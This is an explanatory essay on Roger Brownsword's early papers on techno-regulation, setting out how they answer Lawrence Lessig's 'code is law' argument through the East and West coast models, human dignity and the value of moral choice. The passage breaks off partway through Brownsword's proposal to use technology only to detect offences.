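# Roger Brownsword's early papers on techno-regulation and their response to Lessig's "code is law"

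## Lessig's argument that code regulates, and where Brownsword came in

Techno-regulation is the control of conduct by design. A regulator arranges products, places or people to make an unwanted act impossible, instead of telling people not to do it. For example, a row of bollards at a park gate keeps cars out whether or not drivers would obey a sign forbidding them. The English legal scholar Roger Brownsword wrote three early papers on techno-regulation: *What the World Needs Now* (2004), *Code, control, and choice* (2005) and *Neither East Nor West, Is Mid-West Best?* (2006). He asked what a community loses when its regulators stop addressing people and rely on design, even good design. He took the problem from Lawrence Lessig, an American law professor who had worked it out for the internet in the late 1990s under the slogan "code is law".

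### How code regulates

In the mid-1990s many people who wrote about the internet thought that governments could not regulate it. Lessig thought they were mistaking a feature of one design for a feature of the internet itself. In *The Laws of Cyberspace*, a talk given in Taipei, Lessig (1998) compared the networks of two universities where he had taught. At Chicago anyone could plug a machine into a network jack and go online anonymously, because the provost, a scholar of free speech, wanted the network to protect speech as strongly as the First Amendment does. Harvard admitted only registered machines and could trace what each of them did. Both networks ran on the same basic internet protocols. The freedom at Chicago came from an administrator's decision, and another administrator could decide differently.

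Lessig's book *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* followed in 1999, and Brownsword worked from that edition. Lessig (2006), in *Code version 2.0*, changed some of the examples and kept the argument, which starts from a person (he draws a "pathetic dot") who wants to smoke. Four things stand in the smoker's way:

- **Law.** Shops may not sell cigarettes to anyone under eighteen, and nobody may smoke on an aeroplane or in a lift.
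- **Social norms.** A smoker asks the other passengers before lighting up in a private car, though not before lighting up at a picnic.
- **The market.** Price limits how much people smoke, and the range of brands on sale limits what they smoke.
- **Architecture.** This is Lessig's word for how a thing is built. Nicotine makes a cigarette hard to give up, and a strong smell reduces the number of places where anyone can smoke it.

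Lessig argues that the four constraints together regulate the smoker. On the internet, the fourth constraint is code, the software and hardware that determine what a user can do.

Lessig had reached the list in stages. *The Constitution of Code* (1997) named only three constraints, with "nature" in the place of architecture and the market in a footnote, but it explained more clearly how the constraints differ. Law and norms work by threatening people with later consequences, from a court or from neighbours. A brick wall blocks the view immediately, whether or not anyone fears a penalty. Software works like the wall. An ordinary customer of America Online, the big subscription service of the day, could not enter without a password. But people write software and can rewrite it, which they cannot do with nature, so code reflects someone's choice about how others will live, even though those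 others experience it as a fact. Lessig therefore called code "a kind of naturalized politics".

A government that wants drivers to wear seat belts can pass a law requiring them, fund a campaign to shame those who don't, or subsidise insurers who charge belt-wearers less. It can also order manufacturers to build cars that won't start until the driver buckles up. In the last three cases, the law acts on one of the other constraints, which then acts on the driver.

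Lessig distinguished East Coast code, the statutes that Congress enacts in Washington, from West Coast code, the software that programmers write in Silicon Valley and in Redmond, where Microsoft has its headquarters. He expected East Coast code to gain power over West Coast code as software became a business. Volunteers and university hackers could ignore Washington's rules on encryption, but Netscape and IBM could not, since they had products to sell and a great deal to lose. The rules slowed the spread of encryption in commercial software, even though any determined programmer could still get hold of it.

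Brownsword borrowed Lessig's coast names, which mark two kinds of code at work in one country, and used them for two whole societies. His East coast model regulates by a mix of rules, pressure and markets, while his imagined West coast model regulates by design alone.

### The law and the password

Brownsword built on a passage from Lessig (1996), *The Zones of Cyberspace*, a short article in the *Stanford Law Review*. He quoted the passage in 2005 and again, at length, in 2006.

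Lessig begins with ordinary law, which depends on people deciding to conform, and they often decide not to. The regulator of a computer system can keep trespassers out by installing passwords, without having to threaten or persuade anybody. This makes code more efficient, but Lessig adds that its perfection also "makes it something different". People obey a law of this kind because they can do nothing else, whether or not they ought to obey it. He concludes, "In the well implemented system, there is no civil disobedience."

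Civil disobedience is the open breach of a law on grounds of conscience, usually by someone ready to accept the punishment. It requires a law that people can break. Someone who thinks a trespass law is unjust can walk across the field and argue the case in court, but someone who thinks a password rule is unjust can't get past the login screen. The screen removes the choice for the thief and the protester alike. Less obviously, it also removes the choice for the person who would have stayed out anyway because it was the right thing to do, since her reasons no longer affect whether she stays out.

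Choosing between systems is different from choosing whether to obey one. People who dislike the password can go elsewhere, and Lessig's own wording allows for this, since he says that one complies if one wants to enter. A student could prefer Chicago's network to Harvard's, but once at Harvard she could not connect an unregistered machine and answer for it later. The law of a country leaves people both choices. A driver in England is free to emigrate, and as long as he stays he also decides on every trip whether to keep to the speed limit.

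How much the freedom to leave matters depends on the system. In *Code*, Lessig observes that leaving an online discussion group is easy, that leaving America Online may be a good deal harder, and that a regulator who works through the internet as a whole has more power still. Code can even give people more choice about what to see or join while removing the choice whether to obey. In 1996 Congress required television sets to include the V-chip, which lets a household block programmes by their rating. Lessig defended it against libertarian critics by arguing that it gave viewers more control over what came into the house, but a child whose household has blocked a programme cannot choose whether to obey.

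Lessig's claim in the 1996 passage depends on the code being "well implemented". He grants that hackers can sometimes choose whether to obey. He also accepts the legal scholar Tim Wu's point that people write code to get round the law as well as to enforce it. He answers that locks are still useful even though thieves can pick them. That is a good answer if the question is whether code controls most people most of the time. But because some people can still disobey code, the clean contrast between law, which people decide whether to obey, and code, which leaves them no decision, describes a limiting case. Brownsword later made that limiting case his subject, presenting it openly as a thought experiment.

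### What worried Lessig

In *Code*, Lessig worries mainly about politics, and above all about control that nobody can see. He is less concerned with the loss of a person's choice whether to comply. Speed bumps, for example, slow cars through the shape of the road, while a speed limit does so through the threat of a fine. The bumps don't trouble Lessig, because drivers know that someone put them there deliberately.

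Lessig's contrasting case is racial segregation in American housing. Until 1948 the deeds of a house could include a covenant, a promise not to sell to people of a particular race. By one estimate such covenants closed a quarter of the properties in south Chicago to African Americans. Lessig calls them awful but grants them "a certain integrity", because anyone who read one knew what it was for. After the Supreme Court ruled against them in *Shelley v Kraemer*, local communities turned to roads and zoning. They put highways without easy crossings between neighbourhoods and used railway tracks as dividing lines. Segregation continued, but now it looked like the result of many families' choices about where to live. An explicit rule would by then have been plainly illegal, whereas with the road plan, Lessig writes, "the government gets an effect at no political cost".

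So control by architecture can avoid the checks that constrain a legislature. Courts have no rule to strike down, and voters don't know who is responsible, or even that anyone is. Lessig's remedy is publicity. He wants the state to act openly where it can, and where it acts through software, he wants it to use open code, which a knowledgeable outsider can inspect. The FBI's Carnivore system, built in the late 1990s to pick a suspect's messages out of general e-mail traffic, did not meet that standard. The contract let the supplier keep the program secret, so the public had to rely on the government's account of what it did.

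Lessig worried about business as well as the state. In the preface to the first edition he recalls two science-fiction writers who spoke at a conference in 1996. Vernor Vinge imagined a government that enforced its laws through computers spread everywhere, and Tom Maddox added business as the government's ally. Lessig expected government and business to act together. His example is copy protection. Music and film companies write software that stops people copying, and in 1998 Congress banned tools for getting round it. A businessman wrote to a magazine that he preferred software companies to governments "any time", since the companies do not carry guns and badges. Lessig replied that the man had conceded the point that companies also try to control what people do.

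Almost all of these complaints would fall away if the control were public and a legislature had properly adopted it. Lessig says as much, writing that if there were a way to stop drunk drivers through code, "I'd be all for it." He also worries that easy and effective regulation may endanger values nobody has yet thought through, but he leaves this worry general. His discussion leaves out the person who decides whether to follow the norm, and who might have left the car at home because driving drunk is wrong.

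### Brownsword's way in

In 2005 Brownsword held posts at King's College London and the University of Sheffield, and he had written on contract law, bioethics and the philosophy of law. He and Deryck Beyleveld had published *Law as a Moral Judgment* (1986), which ties the concept of law to morality and rests on the American philosopher Alan Gewirth's theory of rights. Given that view, he was bound to be interested in what happens to law when people can comply without making any judgment.

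Brownsword's background in contract law shows in a footnote to the 2005 article, where he treats *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), with hindsight, as an early private-law counterpart to Lessig's examples. The layout of the car park in that case led motorists to an automatic barrier with no attendant, and so into a contract. Motorists could easily see that someone had designed the entrance that way. The Court of Appeal was more concerned about the small print, which excluded the operators' liability for negligence and which drivers had little chance to read.

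Bioethics changed the problem more. Brownsword published an article on the regulation of human genetics in 2004, and he came to Lessig's question with that material in mind. His 2005 article suggests defining code as any way of channelling conduct that bypasses practical reason, meaning a person's own reasoning about what to do. Regulation in his stricter sense engages that reasoning. On this definition a drug or an altered gene can be code as much as a password can, and the 2006 paper adds biotechnology, nanotechnology and neurotechnology to Lessig's passage. The reply that people can go elsewhere is much weaker for genes, because nobody can leave their genome the way a user can leave a network.

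Brownsword's 2005 article narrows the question by using "regulator" to mean only government, at any level from local to international, which excludes companies, professions and pressure groups. Brownsword knew that theorists of regulation would find this unhelpful, and said that he was removing some trees to see the wood. As a result, the article omits Lessig's alliance of commerce and state, the part of *Code* that best describes who writes most software.

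The 2004 chapter appeared in a volume on human rights and global governance that Brownsword edited for the Oxford publisher Hart (pp 203–234). The 2005 article opened volume 25 of *Legal Studies* (pp 1–21). Brownsword presented the sequel at the University of Edinburgh in February 2006, and the online journal *SCRIPT-ed* published it in March.

While the 2005 article was in press, a colleague, Colin Scott, showed Brownsword a paper by Lee Tien, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital civil liberties group. In *Architectural Regulation and the Evolution of Social Norms* (2004), Tien imagines a neighbourhood where drug dealers use coin payphones because nobody can trace the calls. Someone then removes the phones. The dealers have lost an option, but they have no new duty and face no new penalty. They can now disobey only by moving to another district or finding a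 way round, such as buying disposable mobiles. Everyone else loses the phones too, and a visitor who cannot find one will put it down to bad luck. Tien argues that regulators who use ordinary legal rules treat people as choosers, while those who use architecture treat them as things to manipulate, which he describes as a loss of moral agency.

In his last footnote, Brownsword pointed out that his paper and Tien's had independently reached "very similar reservations", although his came from Britain and a background in biotechnology, and Tien's from America and a background in information technology. He hoped this would give pause to anyone who took the issue for a local eccentricity. The agreement is fair evidence that it wasn't, though the two papers agree less closely than the footnote suggests. Tien is still largely extending Lessig's worry about hidden control, arguing that people lose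 moral agency because they do not notice that anyone has shaped their situation. Brownsword was reluctant to accept technological control even if it was fully disclosed and well-meaning regulators built in exactly the moral code he would have chosen himself.

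## The case for control by design in the 2005 article

*Code, control, and choice* starts from regulators who have no special liking for technology but want their measures to work. They have learned that ordinary prohibitions often disappoint. Brownsword remarks that the criminal law is better at defining crime into existence than at defining it out. Private lawsuits have limited impact. An agency that licenses an industry, or negotiates with it, will be called too soft by some people and too tough by others.

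He calls these people smart regulators, after *Smart Regulation* (1998) by Neil Gunningham and Peter Grabosky. Writing about environmental protection, they argued that regulators should combine several instruments, because every instrument has weaknesses, and should involve business and outside groups as well as officials. A government that wants a cleaner river might fine the worst polluters, leave a trade association to police the rest, and rely on campaigners to publicise any lapses. Lessig's account of law working through norms, markets and architecture fits easily into this approach.

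Smart regulators judge a measure by its economy, effectiveness and efficiency, meaning its inputs, its outputs and the ratio between them. By these tests, it does not matter how the measure achieves its result. Brownsword cites the social scientists Martin Bauer and George Gaskell, who treat norms and technology as serving the same function. Both produce regular patterns of conduct, norms through the disapproval of others and technology by making some actions easier than others. Anyone who cares only about the pattern can therefore substitute one for the other.

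So smart regulation's advice to mix instruments holds only as long as every instrument is imperfect. If one always worked, the theory would give no reason to keep the others. Brownsword accepted this in 2006, writing that people who value the moral life merely as a means to safety have no reason to stay with rules once something more effective is available.

### Two societies

Brownsword's imagined West coast is a society that has found such an instrument. He calls it "purely ideal-typical", meaning a deliberately pure case to compare with messier ones. The East coast roughly describes how regulators work in modern societies.

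Brownsword uses "East coast" and "West coast" differently from Lessig. He counts only government as a regulator, so his West coast does not include Silicon Valley. Lessig's example of a law requiring cars that won't start until the driver buckles up shows the difference. For Lessig, the law is East Coast code because it is a statute, but in Brownsword's terms it is a minor example of the West coast approach, because the government uses the car's design to make the driver buckle up.

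In the East coast view, companies and neighbours matter only as sources of pressure that a government can exploit. This leaves out some clear cases of control by design. In *Lex Machina*, an article on techno-regulation, Gavaghan (2017) recounts how a dispute over publication rights in July 2009 led Amazon to delete several e-books from the Kindles of customers who had bought them. A bookshop in the same position could only have stopped selling the printed book and perhaps offered refunds.

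By adding biotechnology to software, Brownsword also extended control from places to people. In criminology, situational crime prevention means changing the setting of a crime, for example by installing ticket barriers to stop fare-dodgers. For most of the twentieth century, mainstream criminology had instead targeted what forms a criminal character. Brownsword notes that techno-regulation in a sense embraces both approaches. His test case in 2006 is Alex, the violent teenager in Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*. West coast regulators could ensure that nobody like Alex exists, or build in a control that makes him harmless.

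### Law, regulation and code

The two societies differ in how they treat a person's own reasoning. Regulation in Brownsword's strict sense engages that reasoning, while code bypasses it. Brownsword draws this distinction in note 30 of the 2005 article, where he also describes law as the moral ideal-type of regulation, meaning regulation that meets every moral requirement.

Law is therefore a kind of regulation, but code is not. Strictly speaking, "techno-regulation" and West coast "regulators" are both misnomers, though Brownsword still uses the words in their ordinary, looser sense.

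Regulation in the strict sense works by giving people reasons, which need not be moral ones. The fear of a fine and the price of a drink are both reasons, so threats and taxes count. Lessig classes both speed bumps and bollards as architecture, but only bollards are code by Brownsword's test. A row of bollards leaves a driver nothing to decide, whereas she can take a speed bump at forty miles an hour and put up with the jolt, so the bump gives her a reason to slow down but leaves the decision to her.

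Brownsword has kept the distinction between engaging reason and bypassing it more consistently than the distinction between law and regulation. In *Five conversations and new directions for law and technology*, Brownsword (2025) groups law, ethics and regulation together as "normative" projects of governance and classes code as non-normative. He adds that lawyers need not agonise over whether code is law.

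### Three ways to stop a drunk driver

Suppose a statute makes it an offence to drive with a blood alcohol level above a set limit. A man leaving a pub may think about the people he could hurt, or about losing his licence, and drive home anyway. The statute is regulation because it can work only through his decision. If it also meets the full demands of morality, it is law.

Suppose the driver's car has an alcohol ignition lock. Gavaghan describes the version used in New Zealand, where courts have been able to order one since 2012 for serious or repeat offenders. The device is part of the ignition system, and the driver has to breathe into it before setting off. If the reading is above a preset level, the lock acts as code in Lessig's sense, because the car will not start whatever the driver thinks of the rule.

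The real device combines control by design with ordinary rule enforcement. It also requires breath samples at random times during the journey and records any violations, so someone can call the driver to account afterwards. The driver can avoid the lock by borrowing someone else's car. The lock also may not enforce quite the same rule as the statute. The one Brownsword mentions was designed to respond to any trace of alcohol, so it would stop a driver who was still within a legal limit.

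In the final case, the car is fully automatic, so the man can travel drunk as a passenger. The lock only stopped him from driving drunk, whereas the automatic car removes the need for him to drive at all, so there is no longer any need for a rule telling him not to drive drunk.

Only the lock and the automatic car come from Brownsword. In note 49 he says that such a car would supersede the "alco-lock", for which he cites a *Guardian* report of August 2004. The man at the pub, the criminal ban and the use of note 30's terms to sort the steps were added here for illustration.

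Most people would probably welcome the automatic car. It would get everyone home, and it is hard to imagine anyone campaigning for the chance to drive drunk again. This makes it harder to argue that a society should rely on rules rather than design.

### The best case for the West coast

In *Law School 2061*, a review of two of Brownsword's later books, Lucy finds two apparent weaknesses in regulation by rules. Rules are lax, because they leave people room not to comply. Even if the police caught every drunk driver, each would already have driven drunk. Rules are also indirect, because they try to change how an offender reasons instead of dealing with the offence itself. Gavaghan adds a utilitarian argument, which counts only the harm and benefit to everyone affected. When the state lets a harm happen and then punishes the culprit, at least two people suffer whom prevention would have spared.

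In 2005, Brownsword stipulated that the West coast regulators always mean well. This ruled out the natural objection that whoever controls the technology could misuse it, as when a government uses it against its opponents or builds in a stupid rule that nobody can break. He also proposed that the person choosing between the two coasts could specify any moral code and the regulators would build it in. The technology would then guarantee full compliance with that code.

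This large concession rules out abuse of power and, since the chooser supplies the morality, moral error too, at least as the chooser sees it. It also avoids the problem of rules that are too rigid. Gavaghan reports a warning from Britain's Automobile Association that a speed limiter could stop a driver from accelerating out of danger. But if the chooser's code allows speeding in an emergency, the cars on the West coast will too. Hacking is not a problem either, because nobody gets round the system.

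Brownsword presumably granted so much to see whether any objection would remain. If the only thing wrong with control by design is that governments misuse it, the remedy is better government. Under his stipulation, everyone in society does exactly what the chooser thinks right because nobody can do anything else, and the critic has to explain what is wrong with that.

Brownsword also does not argue that right and wrong would lose their meaning on the West coast. In a note on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, he separates act morality, which concerns whether conduct matches what morality requires, from agent morality, which concerns whether the agent acts on a sincere judgment of what it requires. He says that genetic engineering surely weakens the judgments of responsibility at the centre of agent morality, but that act morality would still be meaningful. By the standard of act morality, conduct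 on the West coast would always be right.

Brownsword did not idealise the East coast, where regulators struggle against crime and little they try seems to work. The comparison therefore sets a flawed society, much like existing ones, against a flawless imaginary one. He acknowledged the imbalance in 2006 and gave the East coast a better description. Still, the imbalance makes his hesitation in 2005 more interesting, because the comparison favoured the side he was reluctant to choose.

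### Whose moral code?

The stipulation had a flaw, which Brownsword corrected in the 2006 paper. It works for one chooser, but different choosers might well specify different codes, and then the regulators cannot keep their promise to all of them. For example, on euthanasia, which he lists elsewhere in that paper among disputed practices, one chooser might want a society in which no doctor can help a patient to die, while another wants patients to have that option. No design can satisfy both. He therefore adopted a weaker assumption, that West coast regulators always try to act on their best understanding of what morality requires.

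Brownsword thought that this still showed the West coast in a very favourable light, and he was right, since few real governments would pass the test. But the change matters more than he suggests. Sincere regulators can be mistaken, so the weaker assumption allows for error again, though it still excludes abuse. A citizen may now live under a built-in code that she believes is wrong, with no way to break it and argue her case afterwards. This gives the East coast an argument that the 2005 stipulation had ruled out. Even someone who cares only about results, and has no special regard for moral choice, could use it because she doubts that any government will get everything right.

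### The verdict

In 2005, when he still held the stronger assumption, Brownsword could not make up his mind. A year later he reprinted the article's closing passage to show how uncertain he had been. The passage sets out two visions of human progress. In the first, which he describes partly in the words of the French sociologist Alain Touraine, rational people use science and technology to build a reasonable society, confident that freedom and happiness will grow along with knowledge. They make progress by reducing scarcity and disorder. The second vision draws on Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century philosopher who located moral worth in the will to do one's duty. In this vision, what ultimately matters is how people face their difficulties, and they make progress by cultivating moral agency.

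Brownsword was strongly drawn to the first vision. It seemed perverse to him to reject a system that guarantees people will treat one another properly. Yet he still felt that "the West Coast is a place to avoid".

In 2006 Brownsword considered whether his resistance might come from never having quite believed his own assumption that regulators would behave like saints for ever. He tried his best to make the assumption again, but still felt the resistance. He compared it with the reservations that Castle, the sceptical philosopher in B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two* (1948), has about a community run on the principles of behavioural psychology.

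This is weak evidence against the West coast approach. A feeling may still be a prejudice even if one man cannot argue himself out of it, and it is hard to know whether anyone can imagine an all-powerful government and sincerely believe that it will never go wrong. Brownsword had raised a similar doubt in 2005. Lawyers and moralists would have little to do in a society where nobody can misbehave, and he wondered whether his unease was anything more than their instinct for self-preservation. He concluded that it was perhaps nothing more, but that this was perhaps enough.

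## The case for keeping the choice to do right

Brownsword's instinct against the West coast approach is not a reason for anyone else to avoid it. He looked for a reason in the idea of human dignity, which he had linked to techno-regulation in 2004 and used in 2006 for his fullest defence of moral choice.

### Dignity and rights

Brownsword's 2004 chapter, *What the World Needs Now*, appeared in the part of *Global Governance and the Quest for Justice* that debated whether a world order founded on human rights and human dignity would be coherent. Its subtitle names techno-regulation alongside both. He explained the connection in other works, which may differ in detail from the chapter. Brownsword (2005), in *Human rights*, treated dignity as the foundation of human rights, so that the two "prosper or perish together". On this view, a technology that damages dignity also weakens the basis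 of rights it does not directly affect.

People use the word "dignity" in different senses. In 1995 the Conseil d'Etat, France's highest administrative court, upheld a local ban on dwarf-throwing, although the man being thrown had consented and wanted to keep the job. The court treated dignity as a limit on what people may freely do, and others have used it in the same way against surrogacy, prostitution and embryo selection. Brownsword rejects these bans. In 2006 he uses "dignity" to mean people's capacity to do the right thing for the right reason, which he considers essential to any moral community, whatever its members think of surrogacy.

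In *From Erewhon to AlphaGo* (2017), Brownsword separates the meanings of dignity further. Dignity can be the capacity for moral choice, the basis of individual rights, or a source of duties to oneself and one's community. Techno-regulation threatens dignity in the first sense, but human rights rest on the second, so someone could lose a moral choice without losing any recognised right. Brownsword suggests that Alan Gewirth's moral theory may connect the two senses, though he does not rely on it in this paper.

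### The chaplain's complaint

In *A Clockwork Orange*, the state treats Alex with Ludovico's Technique, an aversion therapy pioneered by Dr Brodsky. The prison chaplain sees the results and objects because the treatment works, saying that Alex "ceases also to be a creature capable of moral choice". Brodsky replies that he cares only about cutting crime.

The chaplain in *A Clockwork Orange* would even say that choosing to do wrong is better than doing right through conditioning. Brownsword broadly takes his side but calls this claim "ultra-provocative", because it ranks the chance of a moral life above having a life at all. Alex's victims, and Alex himself, need basic well-being before they can be moral or immoral. Brownsword therefore holds that choosing to do right, for the right reason, is better than doing right through conditioning, but that choosing to do wrong is not.

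The correction makes the chaplain's view easier to accept but less useful to a regulator. Brodsky could agree that an Alex who freely does right is better than a conditioned one. But a regulator has to decide whether to leave everyone free, knowing that some will do wrong, or to make wrongdoing impossible. Brownsword admits that it is not clear why moral choice should take priority over people's physical safety.

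"For the right reason" is also a demanding phrase. It excludes fear and self-interest, so it rules out a motorist who stays sober only because of the police, along with many other law-abiding people. In the 2005 article, Brownsword cites the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who holds that modern law demands only outward conformity but must leave people able to comply out of respect for the law. On this view, East coast regulation doesn't need everyone to act for the right reason, as long as it leaves them able to do so.

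Design removes the choice to do right, and very effective policing may narrow it. In a lecture reported in SCL's *Regulating Technologies* (2009), Brownsword asked why anyone should worry if the technology matches our values. He answered that people's motives become increasingly prudential, and "we risk demeaning ourselves".

### Three layers of choice

Brownsword divides the moral life into three choices: to aspire to live morally, to take part in setting the community's standards, and to follow those standards when one has reasons not to. In the drink-driving example, a woman on the East coast can decide that she cares about the strangers she might injure, campaign for a lower alcohol limit, and leave her car at home after a party. On the West coast, the regulators have set the limit without her and built it into the car.

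Brownsword says that West coast regulation denies people all three choices. That seems right about setting standards and following them. It seems less clearly right about the aspiration, since a locked ignition doesn't stop anyone from caring about strangers. Genetic design might, and even if it didn't, the woman's concern for strangers would not affect whether she drove.

The division also shows where Brownsword goes beyond Lessig, whose remedy for hidden control was publicity. In 2006 Brownsword tested whether publicity would make the West coast approach acceptable. He imagined regulators making their control an "open secret" by telling everyone how the technology manages their conduct. People might rebel or ask to join in the decisions, but regulators with such advanced technology could presumably design it to avoid that risk too.

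Everyone now knows about the control but still can't do anything about it. Regulators can tell citizens that they have no say, but cannot give them one without moving towards regulation by law, which Lessig calls "East Coast code". They also cannot restore citizens' choice whether to comply. They might offer a virtual world where people could practise resisting temptation, but Brownsword thinks this would never match resisting it in real life.

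A legislature that voted openly and fairly to put an alcohol lock in every car would satisfy Lessig. Citizens would have a part in setting the standard and would lose only the decision whether to follow it, so the remaining objection is to that loss.

In discussing driverless cars in 2017, Brownsword gave much weight to public debate. He wrote that if a community has debated and agreed on how its cars should behave when someone must die, people have not handed their moral responsibility to a machine. He added that a community anxious to preserve moral choice might still let passengers override the agreed setting, even to do the wrong thing, though he conceded that this would, on the face of it, be "a hostage to fortune".

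Lucy, in *Legal Regulation, Technological Management and the Future of Human Agency*, explains why people may not notice the loss of agency. A car that cannot speed looks like a better product, and complaining about the driver's agency seems exaggerated. Yet the driver no longer needs to know the speed limit or decide whether to keep to it. Lucy cites research showing that women in obstetric care and victims in criminal proceedings want to know what is happening and take part in it. This is good evidence that people value information and a say, but not that they value being able to break the rules.

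### Why the reason should matter

In 2006 Brownsword made three attempts to explain why it matters that people do right for the right reason. He first argued from the benefits. People can pursue their own plans only if others respect their basic interests, and someone who does right for the right reason understands this. But he saw that this argument could undermine the case for "East coast" regulation, which relies on law, because it treats morality as a means to safety, and design may be a better means.

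Brownsword then considered the critic Terry Eagleton's idea that being human is something people have to get good at, like snooker, and that success is its own reward. On this view, the moral life is valuable in itself. Brownsword worried that the idea would seem mystical to outsiders and persuade only those who already lived that way.

His last attempt relies on Gewirth's *Reason and Morality* (1978). Gewirth starts with anyone who acts for a purpose, and works out what she must accept if she is not to contradict herself. In outline:

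1. She acts for a purpose, so she must think the purpose worth pursuing.
2. She needs some freedom and well-being to pursue this purpose or any other, so she must regard them as things she has to have.
3. She must therefore hold that other people ought not to take them away, and this amounts to claiming a right to them. Otherwise she would be accepting the loss of what she has to have.
4. Her ground for claiming the right is simply that she is an agent with purposes.
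5. Everyone else who acts for purposes has the same ground, so she must accept that they have the same right.

If the argument works, it binds people whatever their moral character. Brownsword calls it "complex and contested" and refers readers to a book-length defence that Deryck Beyleveld published in 1991. The step from needing something to claiming a right to it looks especially open to objection. A burglar may need his freedom and fight to keep it without thinking that the police wrong him by taking it. Gewirth's defenders answer that at this stage the right is only a demand made from the agent's own standpoint, and that it becomes a moral right when she has to extend it to others.

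Brownsword uses Gewirth to argue that the moral life is more than a useful arrangement or a local custom. People who respect others because reason requires it preserve their integrity as rational beings. They may also benefit in the long run, but that is not why they do it.

Gewirth's conclusion does not by itself rule out the West coast approach, in which design ensures that people always respect one another's basic interests. Brownsword also has to show that agent morality matters, so that a person's own sincere judgment has a value beyond the right conduct it produces. He admits that this needs more work, but offers a practical argument. Nobody knows for certain what act morality requires, and in practice people have only their best judgment, so regulators should be extremely cautious about stopping someone from doing what she honestly believes she ought to do. His 2017 paper gives the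 example of a driverless car that will not let its passengers stop to help a stranger.

This argument works only against regulators who can make mistakes. Brownsword ends the 2006 paper still asking whether it would matter if morally omniscient regulators coded people to do right. If it would matter, the reason must be the claim about rational integrity, which is the hardest part of his case to prove.

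### Victims, culture and science

Alex's freedom harms the people he attacks. Punishing him cannot bring back a life, and people who live in fear of him have less freedom to pursue their own plans. Brownsword asks whether it is sensible "to prefer morality to mortality". Defenders of the East coast can reply that the reasons for respecting others are most compelling when the duty is not to kill or maim, and that regulators who remove the choice there leave people to exercise their consciences on minor matters. This reply explains what the community would lose, but it hardly justifies the harm to a victim.

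In 2006 Brownsword also considered a case in which the two coasts are equally safe. He supposed that nearly everyone on the East coast does right for the right reason and that the police can deal with the rest. He preferred the East coast in this case, because its citizens debate their standards openly and have developed a moral capacity of their own. The comparison is a fair test of whether moral choice has any value at all but, as Brownsword recognises, it can't show how much danger an existing society should accept for the sake of moral choice.

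By 2017 Brownsword had named the two sides of this disagreement. "Unrestricted moralists" want people to choose freely to do right in everything, including matters of life and death. "Restricted moralists" also think people have a moral duty to protect the basic conditions of life and agency, but they don't necessarily object to leaving that protection to technology. He asked whether the unrestricted view has any rational basis where rules have failed and technology might succeed, but deferred the question.

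Another objection is that the East coast's attachment to moral choice is just cultural conservatism. Brownsword imagines a "South coast" community that uses dignity to restrict its members' freedom and stresses their duties over their rights. If he criticises such people for imposing their way of life, his own preference seems open to the same criticism. Brownsword replies that protecting a particular moral outlook is different from protecting the conditions for having one at all. The South coast and the East coast can argue about surrogacy only if their members can make moral judgments and act on them.

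That answers the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't show that a community has to be a moral one. Brownsword again needs Gewirth's argument for that. If reason requires agents to live morally, he says, the East coast need not apologise for its conservatism. A reader who rejects Gewirth's argument can still prefer the East coast, but can't use it to answer someone who doesn't share the preference.

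Genetics or neuroscience might also show that nobody ever has a real choice. Brownsword points out that a real choice need not be uncaused. An uncaused action would be random, and nobody controls a random event. He defines a real choice as an action that the agent controls and performs for moral reasons, and he sees no obvious objection to treating reasons as causes. In a storm, the wind may blow a woman over, or she may give up her shelter to a child. Both events have causes, but she acts on a reason only when she gives up her shelter.

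Brownsword admits that scientists could still prove that people are more like clockwork toys, and says he doesn't know whether they are. He calls this objection "a nuclear option" and notes that the discovery would also be a problem for the West coast, whose regulators believe they freely choose to do right. This is a good reply to anyone who admires the regulators for their moral choices. The discovery would trouble Brodsky less, because he can count the injured without believing that anyone made a choice.

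### Learning to be good

Much of the case also depends on Brownsword's assumption in 2006 that people need real opportunities to do wrong in order to develop moral virtue. This is partly why he thinks a virtual world would be a poor substitute.

The Canadian law professor Ian Kerr put the same idea at the centre of his work on digital locks, such as the copy protection on films and music. His *Digital Locks and the Automation of Virtue* (2010) argued that using such locks everywhere could undermine the cultivation of moral virtue. Kerr followed Aristotle in thinking that people become good by doing good, which they cannot do if they have no alternative. "The preemption of wrongdoing does not a virtuous person make," he wrote. Karen Levy describes his examples in a memorial symposium, Jotwell's *Ian Kerr 1965-2019*. As a boy he drove go-carts at Disneyland that were impossible to crash. Later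 he had to carry his shopping several hundred metres to his car because the supermarket's trolley stopped working at the edge of the store's property.

Kerr's sentence can mean that people deserve no moral credit for doing what they could not avoid. That philosophical claim is disputable, since someone who never tries a locked door may be staying out from respect for the owner. His larger argument is that people surrounded by locks will become less virtuous, a prediction that only evidence could settle. Brownsword's 2006 paper cites no study on the point, and Kerr's case, as Levy describes it, draws on philosophy and personal anecdotes. A researcher could, for example, compare how honestly two groups behave in an unsupervised shop, one after years of using ticket barriers and the other after years of travelling on trust.

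Brownsword conceded in 2017 that he did not know at what point design starts to crowd out moral reasons. He also gave a good reason to doubt that a little such design does much harm. People have locked their doors and kept valuables in safes for centuries without destroying moral life, and even a heavily managed society might leave plenty of occasions for conscience. But he argued that a state using technology systematically is different from householders acting separately. He compared the difference to turning up the heat, which is also only a matter of degree, though people are not comfortable at every temperature. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't show how much technology would be too much. Brownsword left each community to decide how cautious to be.

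## Whether the two can be combined, and the path to technological management

Most people would prefer not to choose between a society that relies on rules and one that relies on design. A conversation with Graeme Laurie in Tokyo in September 2004 led Brownsword to look for something in between, and Laurie later invited him to lecture at Edinburgh. In the 2006 paper, Brownsword starts from the East coast and asks how far its regulators could use technology without giving up the moral choice they value. He also asks whether, once they started, they would have any reason to stop short of the West coast.

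Technology can make a wrong impossible in advance, detect it and identify the offender as it happens, or prevent the offender from repeating it. Brownsword built two proposals from these possibilities, one for detecting crimes and one for preventing the worst of them.

### Catching every offender

Under the detection proposal, regulators use technology only to discover offences, identify offenders and bring them to court. They may not design out any offence, even for people with long criminal records. If scientists offered to remove a disposition to violence by genetic engineering, regulators would have to decline. Alex would remain free to choose a life of crime and would never undergo Ludovico's Technique, but he would be punished for every offence if the technology was good enough.

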